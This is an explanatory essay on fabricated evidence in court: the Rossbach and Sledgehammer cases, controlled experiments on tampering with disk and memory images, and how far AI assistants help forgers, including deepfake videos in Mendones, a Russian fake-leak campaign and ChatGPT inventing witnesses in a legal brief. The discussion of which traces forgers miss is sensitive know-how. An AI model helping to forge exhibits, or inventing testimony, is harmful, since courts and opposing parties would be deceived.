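Andrea Rossbach, a nurse, sued Montefiore Medical Center in New York, alleging that her supervisor had sexually harassed her. Her central exhibit was an image of text messages, including a "heart eyes" emoji, that she said she had received on an iPhone 5. eDiscovery Today's *Plaintiff's Fabrication of Emoji and Text Evidence Leads to Case Dismissal* (2021) reproduces Judge Denise Cote's note that iPhones display that version of the emoji only from iOS 13 onwards, which an iPhone 5 cannot run. The receiving phone determines how a message looks, so the emoji's appearance could not be explained by the sender having a newer phone.

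In *Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center* (2021), Judge Cote of the Southern District of New York dismissed a sexual harassment suit that relied on faked text messages and imposed monetary sanctions on Rossbach and her lawyer. Rossbach had said she could not take a screenshot because the screen was cracked and had ink bleed. The Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2023) notes that her image showed no damage and that she disposed of a related iPhone during the case. She also gave the other side a passcode that never worked, according to *Emoji Version Variations Help Identify Fabricated Evidence* on Eric Goldman's blog. The appeal court upheld the sanctions against Rossbach in 2023. Legal Newsline's *Lawyer's client fakes text messages when pushing sexual harassment claim* reports that the court reversed those against her lawyer because Cote had not explicitly found that he acted in bad faith.

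The emoji mistake came from a very small gap in knowledge. The phone was a more fundamental problem, because a working iPhone 5 without the messages would have been as damaging as a locked one.

### The Sledgehammer trial

Somebody with authority acted on the mistake in all of these cases, but in Turkey nobody did for several years. In 2010 the newspaper *Taraf* published documents describing a 2003 military plot to overthrow the government, code-named Sledgehammer (*Balyoz*). Prosecutors charged hundreds of officers, relying mainly on files on CDs that the journalist Mehmet Baransu had handed over. The lead defendant was General Çetin Doğan, a former commander of the First Army.

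In *Plot Against the Generals*, the economist Dani Rodrik, Doğan's son-in-law, writes that problems began to surface within days of the documents' publication. The core document, supposedly written before a planned coup that never happened, referred to actions that the government took only years later, and the supposed plotters planned to work with an organisation founded in 2006. When Rodrik and his wife pointed this out, much of the press and the Turkish intelligentsia dismissed them.

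*Did Microsoft steal its fonts from the Turkish army?* (Rodrik, 2012) describes a document set in Arial and saved in an old version of Word, both normal choices for 2003. But the file's raw data contained a reference to Calibri, which Microsoft first released to the public in mid-2006. Someone had evidently worked on the file in Office 2007 before saving it in the older format. *New evidence of forgery in the Sledgehammer case* (Balyoz Davası ve Gerçekler, 2012), from a website that supported the defendants, reports hundreds of anachronisms in all, including companies and military installations that did not yet exist. It adds that many of the accused had shown they were somewhere else at the time.

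According to *Operation Sledgehammer Defendants v. Government of Turkey* (2012), a petition to a United Nations working group, the defence put the anachronisms on the court record and the prosecution did not contest them. The defendants received forensic copies of the material only after November 2011. Arsenal, an American forensic firm, then examined the CDs and reported in March 2012 that somebody had forged dates and times relating to at least 76 documents, according to Infognomon Politics' *Key evidence in major Turkish trial* (2012). That September the court still convicted most of the defendants, including a general, Süha Tanyeri, who received 18 years.

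Nearly all these accounts come from the defendants' side, but the Turkish courts eventually reached the same view. The Constitutional Court found that the first trial had violated the defendants' rights and ordered a retrial. There, a new expert reported that the handwriting on two of the CDs, attributed to Tanyeri in the earlier case, had been produced by a machine, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Key evidence in Turkey’s Balyoz coup case fabricated*. On 31 March 2015 the court acquitted all 236 defendants (Şahin, 2015, *Court acquits all 236 suspects in Sledgehammer coup trial*). In its written reasons, the court found that Baransu's digital evidence was "definitely fabricated", in the words of Daily Sabah's *Evidence Gülenist figure Baransu presented in coup plot case ‘definitely fabricated’* (2015).

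The headline in *Daily Sabah*, a pro-government newspaper, hints at what had changed. By 2015 the government had fallen out with the followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, whom it now blamed for the prosecution. Many of the anachronisms had been public since 2010. A reference to Calibri helped an Ontario judge reject McGoey's trusts in a single trial, but a similar reference did not stop a Turkish court from sending officers to prison in 2012. The forgers' mistakes helped the defendants only once judges were willing to act on them, so greater skill would have gained the forgers little in 2012.

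### The forgeries nobody found

All these forgeries are known because they failed. Even the videos in *Mendones*, the California case, drew attention because of a visible flaw. A forgery that a court accepted and nobody later questioned appears in the files as genuine evidence, so case reports cannot show how many forgers succeeded.

Suppose, using invented figures, that courts have exposed 100 forgeries. If they expose nine in every ten, forgers made about 111 and 11 succeeded. If they expose one in ten, forgers made 1,000 and 900 succeeded. The 100 case reports could be identical either way. The five kinds of mistake are also limited to those that people know how to find and prove. Anachronisms may be prominent partly because a judge can follow them easily.

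Art historians have long repeated a remark by Theodore Rousseau, a senior curator at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, that we can talk only about the bad forgeries, because "the good ones are still hanging on the walls". The remark is a point of logic and does not tell us how many good forgeries there are. Its wording is second-hand. Muchnic (2005), in the *Los Angeles Times*, took it from a magazine's report on the ten most faked artists, by which time Rousseau was dead. Judging by its subject, his essay "The Stylistic Detection of Forgeries" in *Art Forgery*, the February 1968 issue of the museum's *Bulletin*, is the likeliest origin.

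Harvard Magazine quotes Thomas Hoving, a former director of the same museum, who estimated that 40 per cent of the 50,000 works he had examined were fakes or so badly restored or misattributed that they might as well have been. *The detection of fakes in easel paintings*, by Perrault and Laurent, gives a figure of 80 per cent for the works Perrault had examined, but lowers it to about 50 per cent for the French market because people send experts only disputed objects. An expert's caseload therefore exaggerates how common fakes are, while a list of exposed fakes understates it, and neither gives the share of forgeries that go undetected.

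Successful forgeries sometimes come to light years later, often by chance, and people can study those. Han van Meegeren fooled leading museums with fake Vermeers in the 1930s and 1940s. Art History News' *New book on forger Van Meegeren published* (2011) reports that another of his fakes had recently been exposed at the Courtauld Institute in London, after the Institute and others had believed it was a genuine seventeenth-century work. The same has happened in court. In the English case *Takhar v Gracefield*, a claimant lost because of a forged document, and a court later set that judgment aside. Gatehouse Chambers' *Forging documents in litigation constituted an unlawful means conspiracy* (2024) explains that she then brought a successful new claim based on the same forgery.

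Forgeries discovered late prove that some forgeries pass, and they can help explain why. If one contains an ordinary mistake, it probably passed because nobody looked hard enough. Such discoveries would support the view that most forgeries are flawed and that too few people examine them.

Late discoveries cannot show how many forgeries remain undetected without an estimate of how likely a successful forgery is to be discovered. Two late discoveries in a decade could mean there were 100 undetected forgeries, each with a 2 per cent chance of being discovered in that decade, or 1,000 with a 0.2 per cent chance. The chance also probably varies between forgeries. Re-examination finds forgeries that contain a detectable flaw, so the best ones tend to be discovered only if the forger confesses or an outside record turns up. Van Meegeren confessed in 1945 to escape a charge of selling a national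 treasure to the Nazis, and some experts still believed his paintings were genuine.

Courts probably discover fewer forgeries by accident than museums do. A painting stays on view, changes hands and undergoes new tests every few decades, whereas an exhibit goes into a closed file, and the loser must usually find both the money and a legal ground to reopen the case. The scarcity of late discoveries in court is therefore only weak evidence that few forgeries succeeded there. Measuring how many pass requires knowing in advance which items are forged, then counting the ones examiners miss.

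## How hard tampering proved in controlled experiments

Schneider and colleagues said in a 2022 conference talk that they run experiments because in real cases "we wouldn't be able to notice a good forgery". In an experiment, researchers know which items are forged because they had them made. The group, at the Friedrich-Alexander University Erlangen-Nürnberg in Germany, began in 2016 and later worked with researchers in Switzerland and Britain. The most recent study, by Vanini and her colleagues, took place in autumn 2023. The experiments therefore measured the skill barrier when people still forged evidence largely by hand, before AI assistants could do much of the work.

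Most of the experiments followed the same plan. Participants received a copy of a computer's disk or memory and altered it to mislead an examiner. The researchers mixed these forgeries with unaltered copies, called originals, and handed them out at random. The same participants, or other people, then had to say whether their copy was a forgery or an original.

The miss rate is the share of forgeries that examiners took for originals, and the false-alarm rate is the share of originals that they took for forgeries. Both are needed to judge examiners' accuracy, since an examiner who called everything a forgery would have a miss rate of zero.

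### A planted website visit

In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, Freiling and Hösch (2018) gave each graduate student a disk image of a Linux computer and asked them to make it look as if someone had visited a website and downloaded pictures during a set period. The students had taken a basic forensics course and could change any part of the image with any software. Of the 14 students in the data, 13 made a forgery and 11 went on to examine an image.

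Those 11 examiners received six forgeries and five originals. They caught every forgery but mistook one original for a forgery. In another round, each student wrote a program and the researchers ran it on the computer, which gave the forger less control over the result. Six students finished that round and judged all their images correctly, including two forgeries. Freiling and Hösch concluded that the less control a forger has, the more effort a consistent forgery takes.

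Eight forgeries are too few to establish a miss rate. Examiners who missed one forgery in four would still catch all eight about one time in ten. But the result is evidence against the idea that some training makes forging digital evidence easy, because examiners who missed half of such forgeries would catch all eight only one time in 256.

The student who wrongly judged that the original had been tampered with spent longer on the analysis than all but one of the others. He found log entries recording that the computer had stopped synchronising its clock, and he decided that this could not happen on an untouched machine. The researchers never learned why the entries were there. In his talk *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?*, Leonhard Hosch concluded that anyone who searches long enough will find something hard to explain.

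The 13 students took an average of 532 minutes, almost nine hours, to make a forgery. Examiners took an average of 680 minutes to expose a forgery and 386 to clear an original. Even so, Freiling and Hösch report that every forgery took less time to expose than to make. This is possible because only six of the 13 forgeries reached an examiner, and those six must have been among the more time-consuming to make.

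One student filled a disk with obstacles meant to slow the examiner down, and that image took longer to analyse than any other. According to Hosch, the examiner could easily see that somebody had tampered with the disk but had a hard time proving it. This counted as a detection in the experiment, but the same tactic might help a forger in court, at least if the other side had to pay for the extra work.

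### Memory images

Two years later Schneider and colleagues repeated the experiment with memory images. In their fictional case, the police suspect a man of running a website that sells drugs. The police copy his laptop's memory, and then a power failure makes the encrypted disks unreadable, so the copy is the only evidence left. The students had to alter the copy to make it look as if the laptop had been connected to the website's server and its user had given administrator commands there. None of the students had worked with memory images before.

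Twenty-three students made forgeries and 22 examined an image. The examiners cleared all 12 originals and caught eight of ten forgeries, a miss rate of 20 per cent. With only ten forgeries, the result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere between about 3 and 56 per cent.

Forging took 927 minutes (more than 15 hours) on average, about two and a half times the 375 minutes examiners needed to expose a forgery. The two students whose forgeries passed had spent more time on them than the rest. One of the examiners they fooled had not taken the introductory forensics course, and the other had never tried to make a forgery and spent only an hour on the analysis.

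Examiners mostly caught forgeries through first-order traces. One forger, for example, changed the times in one record but not the start time of a related program. Another swapped the two ends of the supposed connection.

The researchers then ran the detection task as a competition, using the same images, at a forensics conference in Oslo in April 2019. Fifteen teams with 66 members had 105 minutes to judge up to 40 images, half of them forgeries. Schneider and her colleagues analysed only the five teams, with 23 members, that took part throughout, judged enough images and did not mostly guess. These professionals and academics got 159 of 183 analyses right. They missed 16 of 91 forgeries (17.6 per cent) and wrongly judged 8 of 92 originals to be forged (8.7 per cent).

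The professionals' miss rate was close to the students', but they worked far faster, with 105 minutes for forty images, or less than three minutes each. Teams spent a median of eight seconds on forgeries they missed and about two minutes on those they caught. These times are unreliable because the system logged when a team last opened an image, and members could work on several at once. Still, eight seconds looks like guessing, and one team's answers became close to random towards the end. The winning team of three gave one wrong answer, apparently a test entry.

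The spread of the misses also suggests haste. The 16 misses fell on 14 different forgeries, so at least 12 of those fooled only one team. If a few forgeries had been excellent, most teams would have missed the same ones. Only one of the two forgeries that had fooled a student also fooled a team. Careful professionals would therefore probably miss these forgeries less than 17.6 per cent of the time, but the figure is little guide to how they would do against better ones.

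### Why later experiments failed

In their 2022 study, Schneider and colleagues reversed the task, asking students to remove the traces of a website visit without leaving traces of the removal. They ran this experiment twice with students and once in a conference competition, and they considered both student experiments failures. They then reviewed all seven experiments to find out what had gone wrong.

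| Task | Examiners | Forgeries missed | Originals condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a website visit (2018) | Students | 0 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Add a website visit, using a program (2018) | Students | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Add a network connection (2020) | Students | 2 of 10 | 0 of 12 |
| Add a network connection (2020) | Conference teams | 16 of 91 | 8 of 92 |
| Remove a website visit, first attempt (2022) | Students | 11 of 31 | 0 of 12 |
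| Remove a website visit, second attempt (2022) | Students | 2 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| Remove a website visit (2022) | Conference teams | 20 of 54 | 17 of 47 |

The experiments' conditions differed too much to establish whether examiners overlook removed evidence far more often than planted evidence, as the table might suggest. Students missed 10 per cent of the forgeries in the second attempt, while teams in the competition, working from an enlarged version of the same set of images, missed 37 per cent. It is plausible that removed evidence is harder to detect, because someone checking an alleged visit knows what to look for, whereas someone checking for a deletion has to notice that something is missing.

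The first attempt went wrong because of its instructions. The researchers wanted small changes that would be hard to notice, but a student told to "remove the evidence" could erase the whole browsing history or the whole disk, which would be obvious to any examiner. The researchers had to change the background story partway through, so some students knew more than others. They also had not defined what counted as a trace of tampering, so they had to study every report to work out what its writer had found.

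For the second attempt they clarified the rules, gave each student two images to examine and replaced the free-form reports with a questionnaire. But forgers and examiners were paired at random, so a careless forgery might go to the best examiner in the class and a careful one to a student with no time that week. The verdict therefore depended partly on the pairing. It was also unclear what counted as missing a forgery, because an examiner might find no sign of the deleted visit but still notice damage elsewhere on the disk.

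The 2021 competition tried to prevent the guessing seen in Oslo. Teams lost points for wrong answers and no longer learned immediately whether they were right. They also had to state how confident they were, but the organisers multiplied the points by the stated confidence, so most teams claimed to be sure. Some guessed anyway. Together, the teams judged 64 of 101 images correctly, compared with about 50 expected by chance. This result is not an error rate for professional examiners.

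Schneider and her colleagues drew three lessons. Few people have the necessary skills, so researchers should accept small groups and learn as much as possible from each participant. They should test the wording of a task on a few people first. They should also use only convincing forgeries and give each to at least two examiners, so that one tired or careless examiner does not decide the result. The team came to prefer interviews and close description to error rates. That is a sensible way to learn how forgeries fail, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of the share of good forgeries that pass, which is the number courts would most like to have.

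The apparent link between forging effort and detection effort also weakened. In 2018, forgeries that took students longer to make also took longer to analyse. The trend was reversed in 2020, and with more data in 2022 the researchers found no trend. They suspected that the earlier patterns came from the small number of images. The finding that forging generally took longer than detecting did hold up. Both sides did most of the work by hand, so anything that speeds up one side more than the other would change the gap.

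Schneider and her colleagues offer one explanation of why tampering is hard, which they call a qualitative and probably subjective insight. A forger who has to change only content, such as the words in a file, has a fair chance of leaving no contradiction. When metadata are involved, correcting one date or reference tends to make another inconsistent, and the researchers suspect that a perfect forgery may then be impossible. A 2026 review of the field by Schneider and colleagues again attributes the difficulty to the inconsistencies that each falsification creates. Pohl, Voigt and colleagues (2025), members of the same group who altered disk images for teaching exercises, similarly concluded in *DiskForge* that a perfect forgery takes more than changing bits on a disk.

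Experienced examiners disagree about whether a perfect forgery is possible. When the researchers interviewed the two best teams after the 2021 competition, one thought it was impossible and the other thought it was possible with enough effort.

### Examiners who expected forgeries

The examiners in these experiments knew that some of the images were forgeries, and the students in 2018 knew that an image was as likely to be forged as genuine. Hosch compared this to a case in which the defence accuses a police officer of planting evidence. In most cases nobody has raised the possibility of tampering. An examiner who expects forgeries presumably looks harder for them, so the miss rates in the experiments may be lower than in ordinary casework.

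The even odds also affect how reliable a verdict is. By the earlier rule for updating odds, a verdict of "original" from the Oslo teams cuts the odds of forgery to about a fifth (17.6 per cent divided by 91.3 per cent), and the students' results give the same factor. A verdict of "forgery" from the teams raises the odds about ninefold, so when half the images are forgeries, it is right about nine times in ten.

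Forged exhibits are probably much rarer than that in court. If ten exhibits in 1,000 were forged, the invented figure used earlier, examiners with the Oslo teams' error rates would catch about eight of the forgeries but also call about 86 genuine exhibits forged. More than nine in ten of the items they called forged would be genuine. The students of 2020 raised no false alarms, but with only 12 originals, their underlying rate of false alarms could still have been as high as one in five.

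Other conditions helped the examiners. The students could spend many hours on one image and had only a narrow question to answer, and most had just tried to make the same forgery themselves. But they were beginners, and their opponents could alter every bit of the evidence at leisure. Hosch thought such complete control was realistic only if the target was very prominent and the forger was something like a secret service.

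The forgers were also beginners with little at stake. Participation in the 2020 study was compulsory but did not affect the students' grades. Someone facing prison or the loss of a fortune might work much longer than 15 hours, or hire a professional. These conditions bias the results in opposite directions. None of the experiments varied one condition while holding the others fixed, so the size of each effect is unknown.

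### The tampering budget

The detection experiments showed that most forgeries failed, but they were not designed to show why forging was so hard. *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* examines that question. Vanini and her colleagues gave students a running Windows computer belonging to the fictional Albert A., who was accused of possessing pictures of rhinoceroses, which the exercise treated as illegal. Albert had read in an email that such pictures were illegal and downloaded some a minute later. Each student had to make the download appear to have come first, to support his claim that he had not known they were illegal.

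The students had two weeks and kept a logbook. Of the 35 on the course, 17 started the study and ten completed the task. Three of those ten also gave interviews. All ten chose to move only one of the two events; half moved the email and half moved the download.

These limits already affected which event participants chose to move. Several chose the one whose records they already understood. Those who moved the email expected this to require fewer changes, and one explained, "My idea was to change as little as possible". Three left the email alone because the mail server might hold an unaltered copy.

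The students left some traces unaltered because they lacked the knowledge to change them. One left the system's event logs alone because he did not know where the relevant entries were or how to change them. Another also left the logs alone, having found no clear sign of his own actions in them. Both considered deleting the logs but decided that would look too suspicious.

Technical restrictions stopped others. One student had planned to use only what was already on the computer, but could not get it to work and had to install something new. The computer's virus protection treated another student's software as a threat. A third misused a program and overwrote all the free space on the disk. The researchers add that some records are hard to change by design, because the system restricts access to them, encrypts them or includes a check that fails if they are altered.

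Time was the remaining limit, because removing second-order traces can leave more of them. Two students barely tried to remove them, and one of the two wrote that the job would be "practically impossible and would continue indefinitely". Three others tried to leave few new traces but did little about those they left. The other five repeatedly went back to remove their traces, and the one who went furthest described a "chain of issues" that got harder with each round.

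The students put their limited time and effort first into the records most closely tied to the event they were moving, and only a few reached the file system's deeper records. In the shorter version of the study, published in DFRWS's *Proceedings of the inaugural Digital Forensics Doctoral Symposium* (2025), the researchers argue that people with limited time and effort will probably fail to make a perfect forgery.

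That argument depends on how many new traces each correction leaves, as a simple calculation of our own shows. Suppose a forger starts with ten traces to correct, and each correction leaves r new ones on average. If r is below 1, the total number of corrections is 10 ÷ (1 − r), which is 20 when r is 0.5 and 100 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the work never ends. A forger who has time for 40 corrections will finish in the first case and fail in the others. Help that made each correction quick enough would let him finish all 100, but where r is 1 or more, he could finish only if it also taught him to leave fewer traces. Nobody has measured r for a real computer, and it surely differs from one kind of record to another.

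Nearly all the students planned to spend only two to four hours a week on the task, or four to eight hours in total, and most described themselves as only moderately motivated. Most also normally used Linux, so Windows was less familiar to them. The researchers chose the task to represent an ordinary computer user, and the findings seem reasonable for such a person, though not for a determined expert. The study explains why people leave traces, but it did not measure how many of the ten altered computers would have passed an examination.

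Students overcame their lack of knowledge more easily than any other limit. Four started with little experience of Windows forensics. Three of them caught up with their better-informed classmates before altering anything, by reading, experimenting and, in some cases, asking an AI system. One of those three then did the most thorough clean-up in the study. The other two were the only students who barely attempted it.

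## How much AI helps an unskilled forger

AI assistants readily supply knowledge, the limit that Vanini's students found easiest to overcome. How much that helps an unskilled forger depends on which part of the job is hard. The forger must make an item, such as a voice recording or a page on a company's letterhead, that looks or sounds genuine. The item must also be consistent with whatever an examiner may compare it with, including its own metadata, the device that supposedly produced it, the other exhibits and what witnesses remember. Apart from traces of the tool, nearly all the mistakes that exposed past forgers were inconsistencies of this kind. The evidence that AI helps is much stronger for making the item than for making it consistent.

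### The Mendones videos

AI did neither task well enough in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, the California suit with the barely moving faces. Ariel and Maridol Mendones were suing a property company. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* notes that they represented themselves. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment, a ruling in their favour without a trial, and attached exhibits that included video testimony. According to eDiscovery Today, Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that nine of the exhibits had been made or altered with generative AI.

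Two of the videos supposedly showed a witness named Geri Haas. The plaintiffs had also filed a third video, which appeared to show the real Haas in an ordinary conversation, so the judge could compare them. According to the judge's order, quoted at length by Michael Berman, who writes on electronic evidence, the figures in the two suspect videos spoke in a monotone, chose odd words and did not pause where a person would. Their accent differed from the real woman's, and their mouths did not match their words. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* also describes a jarring cut, after which the movements repeat.

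At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or could not be reached. In July Judge Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to explain themselves under oath. Mendones then declared that the videos involved AI and blamed Haas for supplying them. But according to its metadata, one video was recorded with the rear camera of an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Apple's own AI features require iOS 18 and at least an iPhone 15 Pro, so Kolakowski did not believe the explanation. Berman calls this a repeat of the Rossbach case, in which the plaintiff's old iPhone could not have displayed the emoji in her exhibit.

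The argument about the phone has a gap, because someone can record a video on an old phone and later alter it with AI on another machine. The file would then no longer be the plain phone recording its metadata described. Kolakowski had separate grounds for distrusting the metadata, which included entries that do not normally appear there, such as a copyright claim. She suspected that somebody with editing access had added them.

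Several other flaws were unrelated to synthetic faces. In pictures supposedly taken by a Ring doorbell camera, a man appeared in colour against a black-and-white background. The plaintiffs said one set of messages came from Instagram and another from a Zoom group chat on an iPhone, but both images showed the same menu bar.

Kolakowski remained suspicious of four more exhibits but wrote that she lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. She decided against a fine and thought that referring the plaintiffs for prosecution would be both too severe and too weak a remedy. She also thought that excluding only the exposed exhibits would be "toothless", because other fakes might get past her or the opposing side. On 9 September 2025, at a hearing the plaintiffs did not attend, she dismissed the suit with prejudice, which prevents them from bringing it again. They asked her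 to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved that AI made the videos, but Futurism reports that she refused on 6 November.

A better video generator would have removed the monotone, the loop and the mismatched lips. Judge Scott Schlegel of the Louisiana appeal court, quoted by Legal Futures, thought many judges would already struggle to recognise the technology's output. But no generator could have removed the genuine recording of Haas from the court file, explained why the witnesses were unavailable, or made Haas herself confirm the testimony.

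Those other flaws might never have come to light, however, if the faces had been convincing. The videos were among the first things that made Kolakowski suspicious, and nobody appears to have planned a forensic examination in advance. The two tasks are therefore connected:

chance that a forgery passes = chance that nobody checks it + (chance that somebody checks it × chance that it survives the check)

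Suppose, using invented figures, that a crude fake prompts a proper check 80 per cent of the time and that one forgery in ten survives such a check. The crude fake then passes 28 per cent of the time. A convincing fake that prompts a check only 20 per cent of the time passes 82 per cent of the time, even though AI has not made it more consistent with the other evidence. If courts check every exhibit, both fakes pass 10 per cent of the time. AI help in making a fake therefore benefits forgers most in courts that examine evidence only when it looks wrong.

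### Invented testimony and fake leaks in 2026

Few AI-made exhibits from 2026 have a public record as full as the one in *Mendones*. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reports that in September, New Mexico's highest court said a defence lawyer's brief in a murder appeal contained police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer says this was an accident. If so, the passages were not forged evidence, which requires an intention to mislead. They still illustrate both tasks. A chatbot produced testimony plausible enough for a lawyer to file, apparently without anyone asking it to deceive. But the trial left an official record that neither the lawyer nor the chatbot could alter, and invented testimony will not be in it.

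The clearest deliberate example is a Russian campaign in Latin America, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), that aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). They told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories and that one had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

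A supposed leak suits a forger who can make a document but cannot fake where it came from. Readers expect leakers to stay anonymous, so they don't find it odd when there is no original, named source or chain of custody. A court normally expects the party presenting a document to explain where it came from. The Russian campaign is therefore evidence that AI-made documents can be useful for propaganda, but much weaker evidence that they would survive a lawsuit in which the other side asks for the original.

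Thomson Reuters lists fabricated receipts, along with deepfake videos and manipulated photographs, among the AI-made items that people pass off as authentic. Like McGoey's trust declaration, a receipt has no security printing to copy, but a card payment also leaves a record with a bank.

Nobody has a good count of such forgeries. Many of the published figures come from companies that sell detection software, which benefit from high numbers. *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, from the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that supports American state courts, describes a rise in fabricated evidence. That is plausible, but courts could also be noticing more fakes because judges have been looking harder since *Mendones*.

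### Device histories written by language models

Most forgers in the pre-AI experiments failed because they could not keep a whole computer consistent. *Addressing the dataset gap problem with Generative AI* (Plankl, Göbel and Baier, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a language model can do that, although it was not about forgers. Teachers and software testers need realistic disk images, but privacy law makes real ones scarce, so the researchers had language models write fictional cases.

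The model first invented the people involved, including a suspect, an outside accomplice and some innocent users. It then wrote a plot, the relationships between the people and a timetable of what each person did on a shared computer. An existing program carried out that timetable on a simulated Windows machine, which recorded the activity much as an ordinary computer would.

The result was largely coherent. The final timetable ran without manual correction. When the researchers examined the disk with standard forensic software, they found the planned accounts, files, browsing traces and sent emails in a sensible order and with plausible times. They could also distinguish the suspect's activity from the innocent user's. In a separate test, browsing histories generated with a model's help had working addresses, accurate page titles and believable paths from one page to the next.

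GPT-4o-mini, the inexpensive OpenAI model the researchers began with, generated histories in which people acted without first switching to their own accounts and opened files that didn't exist yet. Rewording the instructions never reliably fixed this, but GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons before it answers, followed the rules. Models also made up settings for email providers, so the researchers gave them a list of settings known to work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did not use the list and kept making them up. Some entries specific to the Firefox browser still prevented the researchers from producing reliable histories fully automatically.

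Dates were another weakness. When the prompt didn't specify a time, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually set their stories in 2023 and GPT-5-mini set them in 2025. The researchers suspect that models default to the period their training data covered. A forger would presumably specify the date, but the same tendency might affect details the forger doesn't think to specify.

The logical errors shrank with one change of model, so they are a poor guide to what a model released in late 2026 would do. Fixing the factual errors, however, required someone to notice them and supply the right information. False mail settings are easy to notice because the mail does not go out, but a detail that is wrong for its supposed date causes no such failure.

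Plankl and his colleagues were also less constrained than most forgers, because their characters had no bank, employer or telephone company whose records the data on the computer had to match. A forger usually has to fit a false event into the existing history of a real person and a real machine. The researchers prefer manual work for small sets of data that need precise control, and forging one particular event is that kind of work. The software that carries out such timetables can also leave traces on the disk, a problem other researchers had already studied.

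The researchers examined the disk themselves and report no test in which examiners had to tell it from a real one. They showed that a model can plan a believable stretch of computer use, but they did not show how often such a disk would deceive someone who suspected it.

### What models know about digital forensics

Standard tests give a rough idea of how much forensic advice a model could offer. In a 2025 test of 14 language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered about 93 per cent of 700 multiple-choice questions on digital forensics correctly. It did far worse on practical work, solving 47 of 150 forensic puzzles and giving wrong answers to the other 103. No model solved more than five of roughly 500 tasks that required writing a program to find particular text on a disk image. These results may understate what AI can do, because the test left out reasoning models and allowed no trial and error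 on the puzzles.

*CTFusion* (2026) found a similar weakness in live security competitions, where software agents built on three models from 2024 and 2025 solved 5 to 7 per cent of the problems. Forensics was among the hardest categories. The same three models solved 11 to 17 per cent of an older, fixed set of problems. Their training data may have included solutions to the older problems, or those problems may have been easier.

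Newer models are considerably better at security tasks. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested 11 models on 229 questions about 25 simulated security incidents. They rewrote the questions so that models could not simply recall published answers, and set the standard at the level of a junior analyst. Recent models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly outperformed older ones, especially on the more complex tasks, but still had much room to improve. On a different set of security problems, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 per cent, at an average cost of $1.16 per solved problem.

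These tests all measure how well a model finds traces, and a forger needs the same knowledge of where a computer records an event. A current model could probably have told Vanini's student where to find the event log entries he left alone. So the knowledge part of the skill barrier is already much lower than in 2023, at least for common systems that textbooks describe well.

Finding a trace is still easier than forging a consistent set of traces, because many places record an event and even a small chance of error in each adds up. Jajodia and colleagues also assumed the evidence was intact, so their scores do not measure whether a model would notice tampering or avoid leaving signs of it.

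### Why a forger cannot check the result

Small errors add up across a computer's records if the forger gets only one attempt at each, but AI systems can try repeatedly. Hobbyists have recently used AI this way to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that once took teams of volunteers years. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026), the work suits AI agents because software can automatically check each result against the original game. A wrong attempt wastes only some time and computing, and the agent keeps whatever matches. If forgery worked the same way, a forger could make up for a lack of skill by leaving an AI system running until no contradictions remained.

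An AI system that can find contradictions for an examiner can in principle find some of them for a forger, when they involve material he already has, such as his own device or the exhibits in the court file. Many of the clumsy errors in past cases, including several of Craig Wright's, were visible in files the forger already had.

But the hobbyists have the whole original game, and a match with it shows that their version is correct. A forger has no original to check against, because the event never happened. Wright, for example, could not check his handwritten minutes against the notepad manufacturer's files. The examiner also chooses what to compare after the forger has finished, and someone may think of a new comparison years later.

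The share of comparisons a forger cannot see matters more than the number of attempts he makes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an examiner compares 20 things, AI lets the forger perfect every one he can see, and each of the others matches by luck half the time.

| Comparisons the forger can see | Comparisons he cannot see | Chance that all 20 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 5 | 3% |
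| 19 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 0 | 100% |

More attempts do not change the last column unless they reveal something new about what the examiner will compare. A commercial dispute would usually belong near the top of the table, while a recording of a private quarrel may belong at the bottom, where the video-game comparison fits alarmingly well.

Failure also harms a forger more than a hobbyist, whose agent can produce a thousand wrong versions without harm. The Mendones lost their whole suit over one set of exhibits. A forger can withdraw an exhibit after a challenge, but Wright's replacements for exposed documents only gave the experts more to examine.

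### Records of the request for help

Using AI also creates evidence that did not exist when McGoey typed his trusts at home. NPR reported that, according to OpenAI, the Russian operators appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports about their work for their superiors. OpenAI could therefore read these reports and compare the operators' boasts with what had appeared in the media. The account records would have linked the fake leaks to the people who made them even if the forgeries had been flawless.

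A forger who drafts a document with an online assistant may similarly leave the provider with a dated record of the instructions and rejected drafts. If a letter is dated 2019 but someone asked the assistant for it in 2026, the conversation is much stronger evidence of forgery than a doubtful font. The user's chat history may also contain a copy, which a court can order a party to disclose.

These records help only if someone looks for them. OpenAI was investigating abuse of its own service and could search across accounts. An opponent in a lawsuit would have to suspect AI use, identify the right company and obtain a court order before the company deleted the data. A provider is unlikely to notice a single false letter unprompted, because it looks much like the many honest letters that people draft with assistants. Proof that someone used AI to write a document establishes very little by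 itself, so the examiner also needs to know what the person asked for and when.

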